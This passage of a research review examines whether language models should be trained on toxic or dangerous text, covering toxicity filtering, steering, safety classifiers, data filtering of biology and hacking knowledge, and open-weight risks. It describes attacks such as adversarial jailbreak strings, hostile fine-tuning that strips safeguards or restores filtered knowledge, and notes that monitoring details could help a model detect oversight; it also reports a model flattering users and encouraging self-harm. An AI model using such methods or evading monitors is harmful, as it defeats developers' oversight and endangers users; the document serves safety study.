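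The researchers also tried a quality filter, which removes badly written pages whether or not they are offensive. It too weakened the models' ability to identify toxicity, and it made them produce more toxic text. This complicates the explanation, because some of the loss may come from a narrower range of language. Online abuse is often misspelt and full of slang, as is a lot of friendly conversation, so a quality filter may remove both.

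A more recent paper, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), supports the main finding. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained models on mixtures of clean web text and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. As the share of 4chan text increased, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity became better at telling toxic from harmless text, which means the models represented the difference more clearly. The models also produced more toxic text, but they became easier to steer away from it.

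Rathi and Radford's medical experiment seems to conflict with this, since a similar classifier could still detect medical text after filtering. But medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model can detect that a passage is about an unfamiliar subject, whereas a hateful post may consist entirely of ordinary words. Recognising "snake" as a threat is more like telling neurology from infectious disease, which Rathi and Radford's filtered models had difficulty with.

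The evidence therefore supports keeping some toxic text in training, at least for a model that has to judge what people write. It has little bearing on whether to keep facts such as how to grow a pathogen. It also does not show that the toxic text must be raw. *Safety Pretraining* kept harmful subjects and added explanations, and nobody seems to have tested whether models detect abuse better after training on explained or unexplained examples. Such a test would have to include misspellings and coded words, because a detector needs to learn them and adding explanations could remove them.

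### Negative stories in a conversation

A user can also expose a model to harmful material after training by putting it in a conversation. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such exposure affects a model's moral judgement. They wrote 300 negative stories, 100 based on real homicides and 200 about everyday wrongs such as deception and invasion of privacy. Ten models answered questions from a standard test of moral judgement, first without the stories and then after reading some of them.

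Yu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 12% to 31%. These figures seem to be percentages of the starting score. After the homicide stories, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 60.0% to 49.2%, a drop of 10.8 points, or 18% of its starting score. Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell from 52.7% to 38.7%, while Llama-3.3-Nemotron, a larger one, hardly changed.

Yu and colleagues compared the stories only with no added text, which is a serious gap in the experiment. Models often do worse on a task when a long irrelevant passage comes before it, so recipes of the same length might have lowered the scores too. To test whether the stories' wickedness matters, researchers would need to compare them with neutral and cheerful stories of equal length.

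The comparison between first-person and third-person stories partly fills this gap, since both versions describe the same crimes. First-person stories did more damage, by up to 18% in some settings. But the test, part of the widely used exam MMLU, is also written in the first person. Each question describes two short episodes and asks in which the narrator did something clearly wrong. A model that has just read a first-person confession to murder may confuse that narrator with the ones in the test.

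A model's score can fall because it has become too tolerant of wrongdoing or too strict. Yu and colleagues found that GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 began to excuse mildly bad behaviour, while Mistral-7B and several others condemned harmless acts. A few scores rose, which the researchers attributed to unstable answers that happened to be right. If so, instability could also explain some of the falls. Their summary of how different models failed includes two Qwen models that are not on their list of models tested.

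The examples of advice are more worrying than the scores. After stories about bullying, a model acting as a school counsellor told a student that "most people only watch from a distance" and that it might be safer to stop hoping for help. Without the stories, it had suggested talking to someone the student trusted. The cynical reply breaks no obvious rule, so a filter that looks for banned content would probably let it through. Yu and colleagues do not report how often such replies occurred.

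Even if the effect is real, it differs from what Newton described. The stories changed the models' context but not their parameters, so a new conversation would start without them. Training on harmful examples can change a model more lastingly, as emergent misalignment shows. The closer human parallel may be someone who watches a grim film and gives gloomy advice that evening. Yu and colleagues suggest resetting long conversations or repeating the model's principles during them. Resetting should work if the stories are the cause.

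### Whether anything like trauma applies to models

There is no good evidence that reading about violence traumatises a language model. PTSD involves unwanted memories that keep returning for a month or more, along with changes in sleep and in the body's response to danger. A model has no body, and it retains nothing between conversations unless a developer stores earlier ones.

Models can produce text that resembles distress. Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 accounts of traumatic events and then a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety in people. GPT-4's score rose from about 31 to 68 on a scale from 20 to 80, and fell to about 44 after relaxation exercises. But a model that has learned to continue a frightening text in a consistent tone would give anxious answers whether or not it felt anything. Yu and colleagues, who gave their models personality questionnaires,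 similarly warn against treating changes in the answers as evidence of a human personality.

Moderators' injuries matter here because someone has to read harmful text to label it. They don't help answer the open question of whether a model can feel anything.

### Giving the harmful examples to a separate classifier

A social media company exposes its moderators to harmful posts so that its users see fewer of them. An AI developer can divide the work in a similar way by training one model, the classifier, on many harmful examples and a second model, which responds to users, on filtered text. The classifier scores each request and answer, and the system blocks those that score too high or passes them to a person.

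A classifier that outputs only a score can recognise harmful content, but a user cannot ask it to write an insult or explain how to make a poison. Developers can also retrain it when slang changes, without changing the larger model. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested classifiers for requests about dangerous weapons. With the classifiers, the share of successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model.

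A classifier can repeat Meta's mistake with "tugeges" on a much larger scale. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites studies in which removing toxic text also removed minority dialects and mentions of minority groups. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that many classifiers used to filter training data have been commercial products whose workings outsiders could not inspect. People whose speech is removed by such a classifier will struggle to show that it is wrong.

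Training an AI system requires people to label examples. In 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had paid Sama's workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a system that would detect such text. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes risks similar to those content moderators face for red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful material and must then read and record what it wrote. If moderators come to believe some of what they review, as Lin and colleagues point out, their mistakes may enter the training data.

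Anyone can run a published model without its classifier, so its developer also has to keep dangerous facts out of the training data.

The main model still has to recognise a lot itself. Suppose an Ethiopian student pastes in a post that calls her father a snake and asks whether the family should leave town. A classifier may correctly mark the post as hateful, but blocking the conversation would be the worst response. The main model has to recognise that she is being threatened, not making a threat, and give her useful advice. To do that, it needs to know what such language has led to, which it could learn from history books and news reports without reading thousands of similar posts.

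The main model must also follow a conversation as it develops. A classifier that read the whole conversation might notice the scattered signs of distress that Peart and colleagues studied, but it could only flag them, and the main model would have to decide what to say next.

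## What the precedents share and how models differ from people

The table compares the human cases by what people learn, what accompanies the exposure, who selects and supervises them, and what happens when it fails.

| Human case | What people learn | What accompanies it | Selection and supervision | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological inoculation | Weak objections to something they believe | A reply to each objection | Almost anyone can take part | Protection fades, or people distrust everything more |
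| Locke's tutor | The vices and tricks of the world | Explanation suited to the pupil | One tutor watches one pupil | The pupil takes up the vice |
| Sex and drug education | Risks, and ways to refuse or reduce them | Practice and, in some courses, true figures about other teenagers | A teacher or police officer takes a whole class | The school can change the course |
| Prison visits | What prison is like | Shouting and frightening stories | Many are already in trouble | More of them offend |
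| Security testing | How to break in | A contract, limits and a report on repairs | Employers may check records, and clients set the scope | Dismissal or prosecution |
| Medicine | How drugs kill, and the signs of illness and abuse | Years of practice with patients | Schools select, regulators license and senior doctors supervise | Loss of the licence, sometimes after a long delay |
| Content moderation | What abuse and violence look like | Written rules and very little time | An employer supervises, with no licence | Injury to the moderator, and wrong decisions |

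Where exposure to a harm seems to have helped people, they usually also had an explanation, practice in responding, a role that made clear what the knowledge was for, or someone who checked their work. Moderators come closest to having exposure alone, and many of them report lasting distress.

The table can't show which of these additions matters most, because the cases differ in so many ways. It does show that text can't supply some of them. A developer can add explanations and examples of good responses to the training data, but a role and supervision depend on who runs the model and who uses it. Most experiments on models have tested only the text, and the results of two of the best known seem to conflict.

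### Toxic text can make a model easier to correct

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues started from evidence that post-training usually bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. If the ability will survive anyway, a developer might do better to make it more distinct inside the model, so that it is easier to suppress.

Their argument is partly geometric. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature of the text, such as toxicity, often corresponds to a direction in that space. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. In a plane, for example, two directions can be at right angles, but a third has to overlap with at least one of them.

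Li and colleagues measure how entangled a feature is by its largest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other feature j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. At 0, a developer can push along one direction without affecting anything else. Three directions spread as evenly as possible in a plane each score 0.5, so moving a point two units along one also shifts it one unit along another. A developer who pushes a model away from toxicity may therefore disturb something unrelated, such as its grammar.

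The researchers first tried this on a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions. When some features were rare in the training data, their directions overlapped heavily with the others. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, this overlap fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. In theory, 12 directions could spread out enough to lower the overlap to 0.43, so even common features still overlapped considerably.

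The main experiment used models with one billion parameters. The researchers kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added 4chan posts, up to 25% of the training data. They then measured how accurately classifiers could detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between words. At 25%, average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, but the classifiers for more heads reached high accuracy.

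Inference-time intervention, or steering, uses those heads. As the model writes, a program shifts the activity of 30 accurate heads away from the toxic direction without changing the model's parameters. The table shows the effect on two sets of prompts. An automatic rater scored toxicity from 0 to 100. Lower loss means the model predicts ordinary text better.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
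|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and the weak steering did far less damage to ordinary writing.

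The advantage is much smaller on the other prompts, where medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar toxicity and similar loss. Strong steering of the 4chan model gave the lowest toxicity but raised the loss to 3.23. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 25 equally likely tokens, compared with 14 before steering.

Adding toxic text also helped other kinds of correction, though unevenly. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5. After fine-tuning on good examples alone, the scores were 39.3 and 37.6. Above 10%, toxicity under steering began to rise again, and Li and colleagues expect that developers will need to experiment to find the right share for each model.

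They also attacked the models with computer-generated strings designed to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a gap that chance could explain with only 200 requests. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time against both. Anyone who has the parameters can turn the steering off, which leaves them with the more toxic model.

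### Missing facts are hard to put back

O'Brien and colleagues had that kind of attacker in mind. Their filtered models, trained without text on biological threats, withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

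The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that never showed the model the possible answers side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

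The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, so computing power would not stop a determined attacker for long. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part may be finding good text to train on. The attack used relatively harmless biology texts, whose makers reported spending more than $200,000 on the datasets and tests that included them. Dangerous texts might be harder to assemble.

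Filtering gives much less protection when the information arrives in the conversation. The researchers used another model to write 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the summary of the relevant paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly describes filtering as one of the most durable defences for published models, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

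Even with a search tool, a filtered model may be less dangerous than one trained on the subject. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their field. They know of no direct test of whether this holds for large models.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology. They had a model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and added the results to the training data. This gave no clear extra protection, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned the subject's vocabulary from the rewritten papers. Recontextualisation carries a similar risk, because a model can still learn what the developer wanted to leave out from a text rewritten for safety.

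### Filtering knowledge and filtering propensities

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. A propensity, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests, doesn't require precise information. A model that has read only polite text still has the words it needs for an insult, so its developer may gain more from giving it a clear internal representation of toxicity than from removing toxic text. Instructions for growing a particular pathogen, by contrast, are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that has never seen those documents can't easily work the instructions out.

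This would help explain why *Safety Pretraining* found more compliance with harmful requests in a model trained only on the safest pages. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models from that study, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

They offer the idea as speculation. Li and colleagues mainly tested how well a developer can restrain a model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested how well a model withstands attempts to retrain it. The different results may therefore depend on who controls the model as well as on the difference between knowledge and propensity. A fair test would apply hostile fine-tuning to models with and without toxic text in their training data, and refusal training to models with and without dangerous biology in their training data.

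Rathi and Radford did something close to the last of these, using medicine in place of dangerous biology. They found that removing medical tokens made refusal easier to teach. The same may not be true of toxicity, since toxic sentences consist mostly of familiar words.

Lee and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with the idea, because their models refused more selectively when they contained more knowledge of the dangerous biology. In a test with open-ended questions, a model trained with their marker token refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, while a model trained only on refusals refused 48%. Precise knowledge can therefore help a model distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones within a subject, even if the model doesn't need it to refuse the whole subject. But the marker doesn't protect a published model, so the result is no reason to leave such knowledge in one.

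Filtering can also change a propensity. Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI from the training text made their models less misaligned, but adding stories about well-behaved AI helped far more. So the distinction matters more for choosing the best method than for deciding whether filtering works at all.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has not worked well for some specialised scientific topics, even though these consist largely of facts. They cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure why such results differ.

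Developers of biological models also rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the data for ESM3-open leaves out many viral proteins. Results from language models may not apply to these systems, because they learn from biological sequences rather than written explanations.

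*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a newer method that alternates ordinary training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. To restore that ability in a model with one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The method makes the model more ignorant through a kind of exposure to the unwanted text, and none of the human precedents works this way.

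### Hacking and manipulation

Hacking requires both facts that a developer could remove and skills that are much harder to isolate. *CyberDualEval* (2026) divides each of its 430 security tasks into three stages. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, a model first explains how poor error handling could let data spill outside its allotted memory. It then writes a demonstration that crashes PHP, and finally tries to use the flaw to run its own code or get into the system. A filter can remove published attacks more easily than the understanding needed for the first stage.

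Attack and defence also draw on much the same ability. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classes 60 of 113 systems as directly offensive or useful for both purposes, and describes reasoning about how systems fail as their common basis. It also attributes some of the ability to the software that lets a model use tools, which filtering the training text would not affect. These findings help explain why removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro left most of its improvement in hacking intact.

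*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that developers should deliberately teach hacking skills to strengthen defence. It acknowledges that details of complex attacks on real systems are hard to obtain because publishing them raises ethical concerns. This suggests that some of the most dangerous details appear in relatively few documents, which is encouraging for filtering. A developer might remove those documents and accept that general security skill will remain, though Casper and colleagues still regard hacking as an open question.

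Manipulation depends mostly on propensity and skill. Someone who wants to frighten a pensioner into sending money can find almost all the information they need in ordinary novels, advertisements and family letters. A filter broad enough to remove all of that information would also remove descriptions of a nurse persuading a patient to take medicine. Developers therefore have to teach a model to recognise manipulation and not to use it.

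The toxicity experiment gives some reason to think examples would help, but 4chan abuse is much easier to recognise than a swindler's friendly letter. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other kinds of unwanted behaviour. Researchers could find out by varying the share of fraudulent letters in the pretraining data and then testing the models on other kinds of fraud.

Some manipulation does depend on precise facts. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model tell when it is being watched. They would consider removing such text, while explaining other accounts of misbehaving AI and adding examples of AI behaving well. A single harmful tendency may therefore call for both filtering and exposure.

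### One model in every role

A company can run thousands of copies of one model, which answer a nurse, a novelist and a poisoner at the same moment. This makes medicine and security testing weaker precedents, because in those fields a person's role helps to settle what the knowledge is for. Mistakes also spread more widely, since a trick that gets a dangerous answer from one copy will probably work on the others, whereas a careless doctor endangers their own patients.

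O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to bring back something like a role. A company could filter dangerous facts out of its model and keep them in a separate database that it connects only for trusted users. The filtered model can still use information it receives in conversation, which is a weakness in a published model but would be useful here. This works only while the company controls the model, and the company still has to decide whom to trust.

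### Outsiders can change the model

An outsider can't remove a doctor's scruples and keep the medical knowledge, but fine-tuning can do roughly this to a published model. Casper and colleagues report that when independent testers attack defences added after pretraining, even the best last for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. People have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

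Retraining can change a model's beliefs directly, which weakens every precedent that depends on good character lasting. Plato's guardians had to withstand pleasure and pain, but no enemy could directly change their beliefs. In McGuire's experiments on psychological inoculation, attackers could only use arguments, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can withstand retraining.

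Publishing a model also makes mistakes permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because users keep their own copies. Casper and colleagues put its downloads at more than three million a month. A private model is safer in this respect, although users may still get dangerous knowledge out of it with clever prompts.

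### Developers and attackers can try again

Plato and Rousseau argued for sheltering children partly because early impressions are hard to remove and childhood can't be repeated. A developer can discard a model and train another without the text that caused the problem, so before release, a bad first exposure matters less than their argument implies. Researchers can also train two models that differ only in their training data, which gives a much cleaner comparison than any trial of drug education.

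Starting again takes a lot of computation, however. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of processor time to train each of their main models, and lacked the resources to repeat the runs and see how much the results varied by chance. A faulty filter may also go unnoticed until a long training run is over.

Attackers also benefit from repetition. A failed swindle usually leaves its target warier, but a model that refuses a request can receive a reworded version in a new conversation, with no memory of the first. Experiments on inoculation typically expose people to one attack or a short series of misleading posts, so even good results would not show that a model could resist thousands of attempts.

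### No career or licence to lose

The penalties that help keep doctors and security testers honest don't work on a model, so those precedents give less reason to trust it with the same knowledge. Regulators can punish the company instead, but this is harder with open models. One group may train a model, another alter it and a third distribute it from a different country. Casper and colleagues warn that these chains make it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm, and the original developer can't monitor what happens on other people's computers.

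### Learning by prediction

Pretraining teaches a model to produce what it reads, so pretraining is closer to imitation than to the study of injustice that Plato wanted for judges. This weakens the precedents of moral education and content moderation, because Locke's pupil and Facebook's moderators could learn about a harm without having to reproduce it.

Developers can partly separate reading from imitation. Rathi and Radford tested loss masking, which lets a model read medical tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. Compared with undoing a standard method for removing knowledge after pretraining, an attacker needed about three times as much text to restore the medical ability of their largest model trained this way, and 13 times as much when the researchers hid the medical tokens completely. The model that could read the tokens refused health questions slightly less often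 than an unfiltered model, so reading without prediction did not make refusal easier to teach.

The aim of that experiment was to keep ordinary medical knowledge out of the model. Researchers could use the same method on 4chan posts or fraudulent letters to see whether a model can learn to recognise a harm without becoming more likely to produce it.
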